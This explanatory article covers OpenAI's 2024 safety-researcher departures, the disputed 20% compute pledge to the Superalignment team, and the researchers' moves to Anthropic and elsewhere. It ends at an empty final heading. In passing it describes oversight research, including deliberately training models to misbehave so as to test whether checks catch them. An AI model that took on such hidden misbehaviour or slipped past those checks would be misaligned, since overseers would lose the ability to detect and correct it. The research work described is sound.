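# OpenAI's 2024 safety departures and alignment researchers' preference for Anthropic

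## OpenAI, Anthropic and the choice between them before 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, makes the rival Claude. Both employ alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than their overseers. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its best-known alignment group, the Superalignment team, and over that year many of its long-term safety researchers left, several for Anthropic. Anthropic has since had an advantage in hiring such researchers, and a common explanation is that the events of 2024 drove them there.

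That explanation can confuse reasons to leave or avoid one employer (pushes), such as a broken promise, with reasons to choose another (pulls), such as better colleagues or a more interesting research programme. Someone who quits OpenAI for Anthropic may have either or both kinds of reason, and we can't tell which from the move alone. Knowing what people thought of the two companies before 2024 helps to separate them.

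### Why alignment researchers work at AI companies

The standard alignment method of 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the answer they prefer from several that a model gives, and their choices are used to train the model further. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, explained in an August 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that RLHF works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A future model that writes an entire codebase could hide a flaw in it that no reviewer would spot.

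Leike's proposed remedies all needed a lot of compute, the processor time used to train and run models, which AI companies ration among their teams. One was to give the human reviewer an AI assistant that points out suspected bugs, since checking a reported bug is much easier than finding every bug unaided. Another was to have AI systems examine the inner workings of a large model piece by piece. A third, which needed the most compute, was to automate alignment research and run many copies of the automated researcher. RLHF used far less. Leike put it at under 2% of the compute for GPT-3's initial training, and an even smaller share for GPT-4. The case for a large compute budget therefore rested on methods that did not yet work, and Leike conceded that he had nothing ready to run at scale.

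Researchers also need access to the most capable models. The companies that train them are called frontier labs, which in 2023 usually meant OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab* (2023) listed, among the good things a careful lab could do, safety experiments on systems more advanced than any available outside. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Leike said that being inside OpenAI let his team see whether its methods helped align the next model. He also said that RLHF had made models more commercially valuable, which gave labs a motive to pay for that kind of work.

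This applies to only part of the field. Leike wanted more theoretical work, praised university groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford, and thought outsiders had to audit a lab's models. But anyone who wanted to run experiments on the strongest models had very few employers to choose from.

### How Anthropic split from OpenAI

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship", and Amodei told staff that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas. Neither mentioned a quarrel. Others left within months,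 including Daniela Amodei, who had overseen the safety and policy teams, Jack Clark, the policy director, and Chris Olah, who led research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Going by the announcement, those who left were mostly drawn by what they planned to do next. People in the alignment community later gave more weight to dissatisfaction with OpenAI. In their account, which they acknowledged was second-hand, staff who cared about safety had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders and lost hope of doing useful safety work there once Amodei had gone. The split was also not between cautious people and people in a hurry, since Amodei had led the effort to scale up GPT-3, partly on the argument that better safety research needed more capable models, according to *What just happened?* (2026), a critical retrospective by a researcher who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI.

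OpenAI continued its alignment research after some of its staff left to found Anthropic. Leike arrived from DeepMind in early 2021 to lead the alignment team. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a partial count of the losses in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). The main alignment group, excluding interpretability, had seven members at the time of the split. In August 2022, four of them still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Hilton estimated that OpenAI by then had about 30 people working on alignment research and about 100 on making models more capable.

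However, the count covers only seven people. It leaves out Olah's group, and Hilton acknowledged that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. It also leaves out the executives above the team, including both Amodeis. The team's leader, Paul Christiano, was among those who left OpenAI, but he did not go to Anthropic. Hilton was an employee when he wrote this, and Altman and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, read a draft. He later added a note that the figure was not a complete picture of the split.

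### The Superalignment team as a recruiting offer

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI made the strongest public bid any lab had made for alignment researchers. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would co-lead it with Leike. Most of the existing alignment team joined, as AIwire reported in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

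The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, make sure it was trustworthy, and have it work on aligning its more capable successors. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check whether its tests caught them. Leike told Filan that he wanted to know the right techniques within two years and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three. If the team missed the mid-2027 deadline, OpenAI would have to tell the public.

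The promise of resources drew the most attention. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The exact wording matters because people soon repeated the pledge in looser and more generous forms.

- "Secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus everything it had ordered, as Leike explained in both interviews. It did not cover later purchases. Suppose that came to 100 units of compute. The pledge was then worth 20 units, and if OpenAI's total later reached 500, those 20 would be 4% of it.
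- The compute was for the problem and not necessarily for the team. Leike told Wiblin that some other group, better at running things at scale, might end up spending much of it.
- OpenAI gave no schedule. Four years was the period for the whole amount, and nothing in the announcement fixed how much would arrive in the first year.

Wiblin nonetheless introduced the pledge to listeners as more than 20% of OpenAI's computational resources. Liron Shapira, in an opinion piece for The Information that urged OpenAI to pause instead, wrote that the team would get 20% of the company's compute. A candidate who relied on either version would have expected more than OpenAI had offered. The pledge was large even on the strict reading. Leike called it the largest single investment in alignment so far and thought it might exceed all the others combined. He said the figure had to be big enough to show that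 OpenAI was serious but leave enough compute to train frontier models. He expected to get more if the team could show a good use for it. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI never delivered even the stated amount.

OpenAI aimed the offer mainly at successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. Leike said they made up most of the people he hoped to hire, because the alignment field was so small. Applicants did not need a doctorate. The team had about 20 members in July 2023, and Leike expected it to add at least 10 more by the end of the year and probably never to exceed 100. When Wiblin asked where talented people should go if they couldn't join OpenAI, Leike named Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

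In December OpenAI extended the offer to people who would stay outside the company. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) describes a $10 million partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt to fund grants of $100,000 to $2 million for university labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Newcomers were again welcome to apply. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half of the money was Schmidt's.

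The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called the commitment "real and meaningful" but was deeply sceptical that the technical plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. A play-money prediction market that Filan mentioned gave the team a 15% chance of success within four years. Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually work at 85%.

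### The board crisis of November 2023

Four months after the launch, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, a board member, took part. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, quickly negotiated Altman's return amid fears that the company would split, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever apologised within days and then largely disappeared from public view. One of the two leaders who had given the Superalignment team its standing was now on poor terms with the chief executive. People online repeatedly asked "What did Ilya see?", though no evidence emerged then that a safety discovery had led to the dismissal. The episode also weakened an argument for trusting OpenAI. Hilton had reassured readers in 2022 that a nonprofit board held the highest authority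 there, but the board's decision to dismiss Altman was reversed within a week.

### What people said about working at each company

80,000 Hours was the main source of career advice for people worried about AI risk, and in 2023 it declined to rank the labs. It said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but under recommended organisations it wrote, "We're really not sure." Some of the people it had consulted had strong opinions about which lab was best, but they disagreed. A reader who said the choice of lab seemed important asked for a firmer view and was told, in effect, that 80,000 Hours didn't have one.

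The advisers worried much more about which role a person took. They thought safety research at a lab could be among the most valuable jobs in the world, but that only someone confident the lab was a force for good should work on making the training of very large models more efficient. They told readers to keep 6 to 12 months of savings, stay in touch with safety researchers elsewhere, and be ready to resign. Experts also disagreed about whether to take jobs that advance AI capabilities at all. 80,000 Hours asked 22 of them and published the 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*.

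People inside OpenAI viewed the company more favorably. Hilton called it "a great place to work to reduce existential risk from AI" (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), but also argued that it should put more of its effort into alignment. He withdrew many of the post's opinions in March 2026, but the post is still some evidence of what a safety-minded employee would say under his own name in 2022.

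Others wanted researchers to join neither company. In May 2023 one critic wrote to 80,000 Hours asking it to put a warning about both OpenAI and Anthropic in its job listings, because many readers would apply without seeing the longer advice. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings and kept most of the rest. The complaint about OpenAI was that it deployed products carelessly and sped up the race to build AGI. The objection to Anthropic was that its strategy amounted to trusting its leaders to behave better than their rivals when AI became dangerous, and that for anyone who lacked that trust it was one more competitor in the race.

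None of these people counted job offers or acceptances, so they can't show which company candidates preferred. On the published record, Anthropic was a respected alternative at the end of 2023 but not yet the obvious choice. That record may understate distrust of OpenAI. In *What just happened?*, the former OpenAI researcher recalled that the alignment community published very little criticism of the labs before ChatGPT, and admitted voting down one critical post, probably out of fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. The researcher now objects to both companies and is judging the period with hindsight, but if others kept quiet for the same reason, some of the distrust voiced in 2024 already existed.

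## Who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024, what they said and where they went

The departures began about three months after Altman's return. William Saunders, who managed four people on the Superalignment team, resigned on 15 February 2024, according to his Alignment Forum profile. His group tried to work out what the internal features of language models mean, and had released an open-source tool for this. At first he answered "no comment" when people asked why he had quit. He later gave his reasons in a podcast interview, which Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. Saunders had come to think that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety, and he did not want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI".

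OpenAI fired two more researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, on 11 April for allegedly leaking confidential information. Mowshowitz, who listed the early exits in *OpenAI: Exodus*, thought the leak was technical and harmless, based on public information. Because the people who knew what had leaked were reluctant to discuss it, he conceded that OpenAI might have had no choice. The firings are not evidence of where either man wanted to work.

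Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit by 18 April and gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and in its ability to handle AGI responsibly. Two others left in the same months without complaining publicly. Ryan Lowe, a safety researcher, mentioned "a few projects in the oven", and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit.

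### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Leike followed within hours with the post "I resigned", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", praised its leaders by name, and said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. Some reports said he had co-led the team remotely after the board crisis, but people familiar with its work denied this to Fortune's Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said he had neither directed the team nor had access to its work since November.

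Leike explained himself on 17 May, the day after his last at the company. (Some reports give that as the date of his resignation.) He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for alignment research. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and they had now reached a breaking point. He made three main complaints:

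- OpenAI was spending too little effort on preparing for its next generations of models. He listed security, monitoring, robustness against attack, alignment and effects on society as areas that needed much more.
- His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute.
- Over the past years, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

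Leike did not mention Altman, describe any particular decision, or tell anyone else to leave. He praised his team and ended the thread by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture, so a reader deciding where to work could have taken it as a reason to join OpenAI and help. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* cites a Bloomberg report that Sutskever's exit finally led Leike to quit, when he was already having trouble getting resources.

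OpenAI confirmed the same day that it was disbanding the Superalignment team. About 25 people remained on it, and according to Kahn the company told them it was reassigning them to other groups. John Schulman, a cofounder who already led alignment work on products such as ChatGPT, became scientific lead for alignment.

### OpenAI's defence of the reorganisation

OpenAI told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the safety team more deeply across its research to help the company meet its safety goals, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reported. In his first public reply to Leike, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

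Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a longer answer on 18 May in a post that Altman co-signed. They argued that OpenAI had helped to pioneer ways of testing AI for catastrophic risks, had taken great care over the release of GPT-4, and had adopted a Preparedness Framework in 2023 to organise its safety work. They said future models would use tools and act on people's behalf, and that making them safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work". This included work on scalable oversight, or finding ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot check unaided, which had been one of the Superalignment team's main subjects. They also promised to continue safety research on "different timescales" and said they would accept release delays if a model had not met their safety bar.

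Kahn read the post as a shift from more theoretical work on how to make later models safe to testing the models under development. Mowshowitz found nothing new in it. The post did commit OpenAI to more than short-term testing, but Brockman and Altman did not answer Leike's complaint about compute or explain who would now decide how much long-term work to do.

Other people made a better case for the change than OpenAI did. Several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it encouraged the two sides to see each other as opponents. Another argument for the change is that alignment methods are useful only if the people who train the models adopt them, and a researcher who sits with those people can try an idea on the next model while they are building it. Leike had made much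 the same argument for working inside OpenAI.

The main objection to spreading alignment researchers across other groups is that their long-term work isn't tied to a product, so a manager with a model to ship may postpone it again and again. A separate team at least has a leader whose job is to object. Outsiders can also count the members of a named team and ask about its deadline, which is much harder when those people are spread over a dozen groups. Holmes also worried that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in late May to advise the board, but its members were Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board.

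Some of the research continued. Kokotajlo, by then a harsh critic, said in August that some researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Others left over the summer, but most of them did not publicly blame the reorganisation.

### Leike and Schulman go to Anthropic

On 28 May Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". According to Mobile World Live, his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. Weak-to-strong generalisation concerns whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to behave well, even in cases the supervisor gets wrong. Researchers study it by having a small model supervise a larger one in place of a human. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, lists Leike as co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

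All three subjects came from his programme at OpenAI, where his team had published on the first two, so he is unlikely to have left for a more interesting research agenda. He wanted to do the same work and had stopped believing that OpenAI would support it properly. Among the people who went to Anthropic, he is the clearest case of someone who left mainly because of problems at OpenAI. Anthropic also had some appeal, since he needed somewhere he could do this work.

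Schulman seems to have left for quite different reasons. He moved to Anthropic in early August, less than three months after taking over from Leike, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, return to hands-on technical work and be among people "deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". According to Dupré's *OpenAI Cofounder Quits to Join Rival Started by Other Defectors*, he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

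By his own account, Schulman went to Anthropic for the colleagues and the kind of work. He had reasons to be polite, as a cofounder leaving on good terms, and he had never led a team that felt short of resources, as Leike had. But he could have been polite without saying anything about support for alignment.

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. Anthropic confirmed his exit in early February 2025, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company was sad to see him go, according to Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025). His departure left Anthropic with one of the two heads of alignment it had gained from OpenAI the previous summer. In a post quoted by The American Bazaar, Schulman wrote that he had enjoyed the "stimulating research environment" and the people, but had found another opportunity extremely compelling. That opportunity was the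 startup of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, according to Goldman's *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup after brief stint* (2025).

### Kokotajlo's estimate: from about 30 to about 16

By late August many more people had gone. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) named Schulman and seven others: Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo told her that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He thought the people who left were "individually giving up", without coordinating, as the company turned towards products.

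The estimate covers staff who worked on the long-term risks of AGI, not the other OpenAI staff who worked to keep current models from doing things like writing malware. It comes from one former employee, who had left four months earlier and was openly critical of the company. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" but did not give its own count.

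Goldman's eight, Sutskever, Leike and the early leavers make 15 exits, or 16 with O'Keefe, which roughly matches the 14 that Kokotajlo's figures imply. The starting number is less certain. Kahn's 25 people were those still on the Superalignment team after Sutskever, Leike and Saunders had gone. Adding those three back gives 28 before counting anyone who worked on AGI safety elsewhere in the company, so 30 looks low. If the true figure was 40, the same 14 exits would be a 35% loss, which is still heavy for a few months. Those who left included both leaders of the team and then their successor.

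### The closing of the AGI Readiness team

In October OpenAI closed a second group focused on the long term. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced on 23 October that he was leaving after more than six years, as Fortune (2024) reported. His AGI Readiness team had advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for increasingly capable AI. Its economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and its other members joined various teams. Some of its projects moved to a new Mission Alignment group under Josh Achiam.

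In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. First, he had too little time for research he thought important, and he felt OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive, although he considered some limits reasonable. Second, he wanted to be less biased and to be seen as independent. Third, he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. He planned to start or join a nonprofit for AI policy research and advocacy.

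In his post, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He still recommended working at OpenAI in many or most cases, and thought safety and security jobs there were especially valuable. Unlike Leike, he was not leaving to do the same job elsewhere, and he believed that policy research gained more from independence than technical safety work did.

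Others left before the end of the year. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November and later joined Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage told colleagues that, with him gone and the team dissolved, she no longer saw a place for her kind of work at OpenAI. She was glad the company had supported it for so long, but she was unsettled by the past year's changes and the loss of so many colleagues. She planned to take a break and had no new job lined up, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

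### Reasons that other people inferred

Few of those who left described their exits as part of a single protest, though commentators often treated them that way. Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders each said they had lost confidence in how OpenAI was handling safety, while Sutskever, Schulman and Brundage gave other reasons. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" in a court declaration that Fortune (2025) reported. He made the declaration in 2025, while working for Anthropic, to support a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is better evidence of what he thought of Altman than of why he changed jobs.

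Goldman gave no individual reasons for the other six researchers on her list. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone, but he suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on AGI risk. Vox's anonymous sources said trust in Altman had gradually collapsed. These accounts are consistent, but they come from people who were already unhappy. The silence of others is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from criticising it.

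In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) tried to infer why the safety researchers had left. He wrote that OpenAI had the best models, excellent staff and huge resources, which arguably made it the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk, so such people would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety work. Six days after the article appeared, Leike joined Anthropic, which also trained frontier models. He could continue his research there, and a researcher with an offer like that might leave over a much smaller difference in support. Salib also counted Sutskever's departure as an alarm signal, although Sutskever had expressed confidence in OpenAI.

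Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a sceptic about near-term AGI, offered the opposite explanation. He thought groups convinced of an impending evil tend to grow more extreme until they become toxic to the organisation that funds them, which then marginalises them. A related theory was that OpenAI's managers had realised AGI was far off and so cut the team's resources. But The Decoder pointed out that Schulman, whom OpenAI chose to replace Leike, thought AGI might come soon.

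In May, Axios wrote in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) that the departures were at least as likely to be the last of the dissent as a sign of a larger divide. The exits of the following months make it hard to maintain that they were the last of the dissent, but are less informative about what the divide was over.

### Where they went

The table gives the first known destination of each of the 18 people named above who left. "Unknown" means that no public statement or profile confirms the person's next job, though most of these people will have found new jobs.

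| First destination | People | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (3) | Leike, Schulman, Markov | Leike's announcement and MATS profile; Schulman's own posts; Fortune on Markov's court declaration |
| Another company (1) | Weng (Thinking Machines Lab) | Press reports |
| Nonprofit (3) | Saunders (METR), O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI), Brundage (planned) | METR staff profile; Mowshowitz; Brundage |
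| Own venture (1) | Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence) | Fortune |
| Unknown (10) | Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Kokotajlo, Lowe, Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Bills, Burda | None |

Saunders has since left METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The sources for where Leike, Schulman, Saunders and Brundage went are their own statements or an organisation's profile, but for the other four people the only sources are reports by someone else.

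Three of the 18 people who left are confirmed to have joined Anthropic, or 17%. Among the eight whose destinations are known, the share is 38%. If the other ten all went there too, it would be 13 of 18, or 72%. The true share is probably well above 17%, because six of the ten (Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Bills and Burda) left after Leike resigned and are the most likely to have followed him. If all six did, Anthropic's share would be half.

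The kind of work people did seems to have influenced where they went as much as their grievances did. O'Keefe and Brundage worked on policy and chose nonprofits, where they could do that work without access to a frontier model. The three people confirmed to have moved to Anthropic were all technical researchers. The table also leaves out everyone who stayed. If Kokotajlo's figure of about 16 is right, more AGI safety staff remained at OpenAI in August 2024 than could have moved to Anthropic, even on the highest count.

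## The dispute over the 20% computing pledge

Leike's complaint about a shortage of compute was the only one of his complaints that could be compared with a published number. OpenAI had pledged the Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. On 21 May 2024, four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to that.

### How OpenAI allotted compute

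Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team's compute came out of OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews, such as for a new project, could ask for "flex" compute, or extra time on the company's graphics processors. Senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati and others helped make the decisions.

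The team lasted about ten and a half months, so it can have gone through only three or four budget reviews. At each review, someone had to turn the pledge into an actual allocation while groups whose work brought in money competed for the same compute. OpenAI's finance chief later called compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and said that more of it between 2023 and 2025 would have brought in customers and revenue faster (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). On that view, any compute the alignment researchers used came at the expense of sales.

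OpenAI's refusals to give the team more compute are better evidence of a shortage than low usage would be. Low usage could have meant that the team had little to run, since Leike had said in August 2023 that none of his methods was ready to run at scale. But a team with little to run would not have kept asking for more compute. The team published its first weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, though one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. We don't know how large the requests were or how often OpenAI refused other teams, and a company short of processors may turn down nearly everyone.

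Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity they had already earned. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to his requests for comment.

### When the shortage began

Five of the sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after the board crisis of November 2023. Because of the crisis, the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about its allocation. One source disagreed and said the team had faced these problems from the beginning.

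Both accounts could be true, since a shortage that began in July could have worsened in November, but they suggest different causes. If the trouble started with the crisis, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise until the team lost the chief scientist's backing. If it started at the launch, OpenAI was failing to fund the pledge even while he co-led the team and sat on the board. The crisis came only four and a half months after the launch, after one or two budget reviews. People who remember the early months as better are therefore comparing with a very short period.

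A later report partly supports the lone dissenter. In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote that Leike complained to Murati about the team's hardware, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*). If she did say that, the board crisis can't be the whole explanation.

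### What the pledge was worth under each reading

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

In this comparison, 100 units is the amount of computing OpenAI could do in one year with everything it had secured by July 2023. The third column shows how much the team should have received by 17 May 2024, when OpenAI confirmed it was disbanding the team.

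| Reading | Units per year | Units due by May 2024 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | about 17 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | about 4 | 20 |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1–2 for three years, then 14–17 | about 1–2 | 20 |

The most generous reading gives the team four times as much compute as either of the other two. It is natural if compute means a collection of machines, because a team given a fifth of the machines would expect to keep them for all four years. A reader who thinks of compute as a quantity to use up would expect 20 units in total. OpenAI's wording allows either interpretation. In the summary at the top of its announcement, OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving the problem but did not say that it would spread the compute over that period, so a reader who stopped there could have expected the full 20% immediately.

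The pledge also shrank as a share of OpenAI's compute as it bought more. If the fleet grows tenfold, to 1,000 units of computing a year, then 20 units a year is 2% of the total and 5 units a year is 0.5%.

OpenAI's fleet did grow about that much. Friar put its capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, a 9.5-fold rise in two years. If the 2023 fleet is counted as 100 units, 20 units a year were 6.7% of the fleet in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. Newer chips also do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year once better hardware is counted, which would lower the 2025 share to about 1.3%. These shares are probably a little low, because "secured" included purchase orders, so the pledge was based on more hardware than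 OpenAI was running in 2023. The share has probably kept falling, because OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

### The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent

Farrow and Marantz were also the first to report how much compute the team received. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% "of the company's compute". A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had its worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

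The percentage has no date, so it could be a share of either the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or the compute it was running while the team existed.

- If it is the July 2023 total, the team was getting 1 to 2 units a year. That is far below both the 20-unit and the 5-unit readings, but it is just what the team would have received early on if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.
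- If it is the fleet at the time, the amount could have been larger. The 2024 fleet was about three times the size of the 2023 one, so 1% to 2% of it comes to between 3 and 6 units a year, and 5 units falls within that range. But this assumes that the pledge covered no hardware on order, and it treats old chips as equal to new ones. With more realistic assumptions the team probably fell short of 5 units too.

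The reading of 20 units every year doesn't fit in either case.

OpenAI could therefore argue in its defence that it always meant to deliver most of the compute at the end of the four years, which run until July 2027. There would have been a good technical reason to wait, since the part of Leike's plan that needed the most compute was running many copies of an automated researcher that did not exist yet. Delivering the 17 units still owed under that reading would also take up less than 2% of the 2025 fleet for a year.

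However, OpenAI probably had no such schedule. Nobody told the team about one, and when Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him that the commitment was unrealistic instead of pointing to a schedule. It seems more likely that OpenAI announced a total without planning how to deliver it, and that the team then got whatever computing power other groups hadn't claimed. Mowshowitz was harsher, calling the promise valuable and "load bearing" and saying OpenAI had massively broken it.

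The evidence for the 1% to 2% figure is decent but not overwhelming. Farrow and Marantz told Remnick in *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman and interviewed Altman several times. But only four people supplied this figure, and some of them may also have talked to Kahn two years earlier, so the two reports may not be independent. Neither publication printed a budget document, and OpenAI has not given its own figure.

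### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In a letter dated 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage safety research was getting.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered nine days later in a letter that NDTV reported. He wrote that the company had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period", and was still upholding that commitment. He added that OpenAI had always intended it for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman posted much the same on 1 August.

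Kwon was largely right that the compute was not pledged to the team alone. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin much the same. But many people understandably thought the compute belonged to the team. The announcement's summary introduced the new team and promised the compute "to this effort" in a single sentence, and Leike gave both versions together when he described the pledge to Filan.

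But Kwon's letter did change what the compute was for. OpenAI's 2023 announcement had limited it to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and described work on current models, including misuse, bias and disinformation, as separate. Kwon's term, "AI safety", covers both. Under that wording, OpenAI could count the compute it used to detect abuse of ChatGPT, and could meet the target without giving long-term alignment research anything more. The letter also replaced the four-year period with a vaguer "multi-year" one.

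The senators had asked about AI safety in general, so Kwon was answering their question. They had also asked about 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, without limiting it to what the company had secured by July 2023. Kwon restored that limit with the words "had secured" but did not point out the difference, which a reader could easily miss. He also described no steps and gave no figure for current spending, so the senators could not check his assurance that OpenAI was keeping the commitment.

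It is also unclear how much OpenAI would count as safety work. Altman told The New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This was one representative's offhand remark, and OpenAI did employ alignment researchers in 2026. Still, the remark does not suggest that the company was carefully tracking compute for the purpose it had named in 2023.

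### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Sworn testimony in the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have settled some of this. Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. On 7 May his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there, and that it would be hard to achieve the mission without the work of the safety teams it had closed.

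OpenAI's lawyers asked her about compute only in general terms. She agreed that developing commercial AI products took a lot of it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She was not reported to have mentioned the 20% pledge, and she had not been on the Superalignment team. There seems to be no public sworn testimony about how much compute that team received. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but that outcome doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

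### What a candidate could infer

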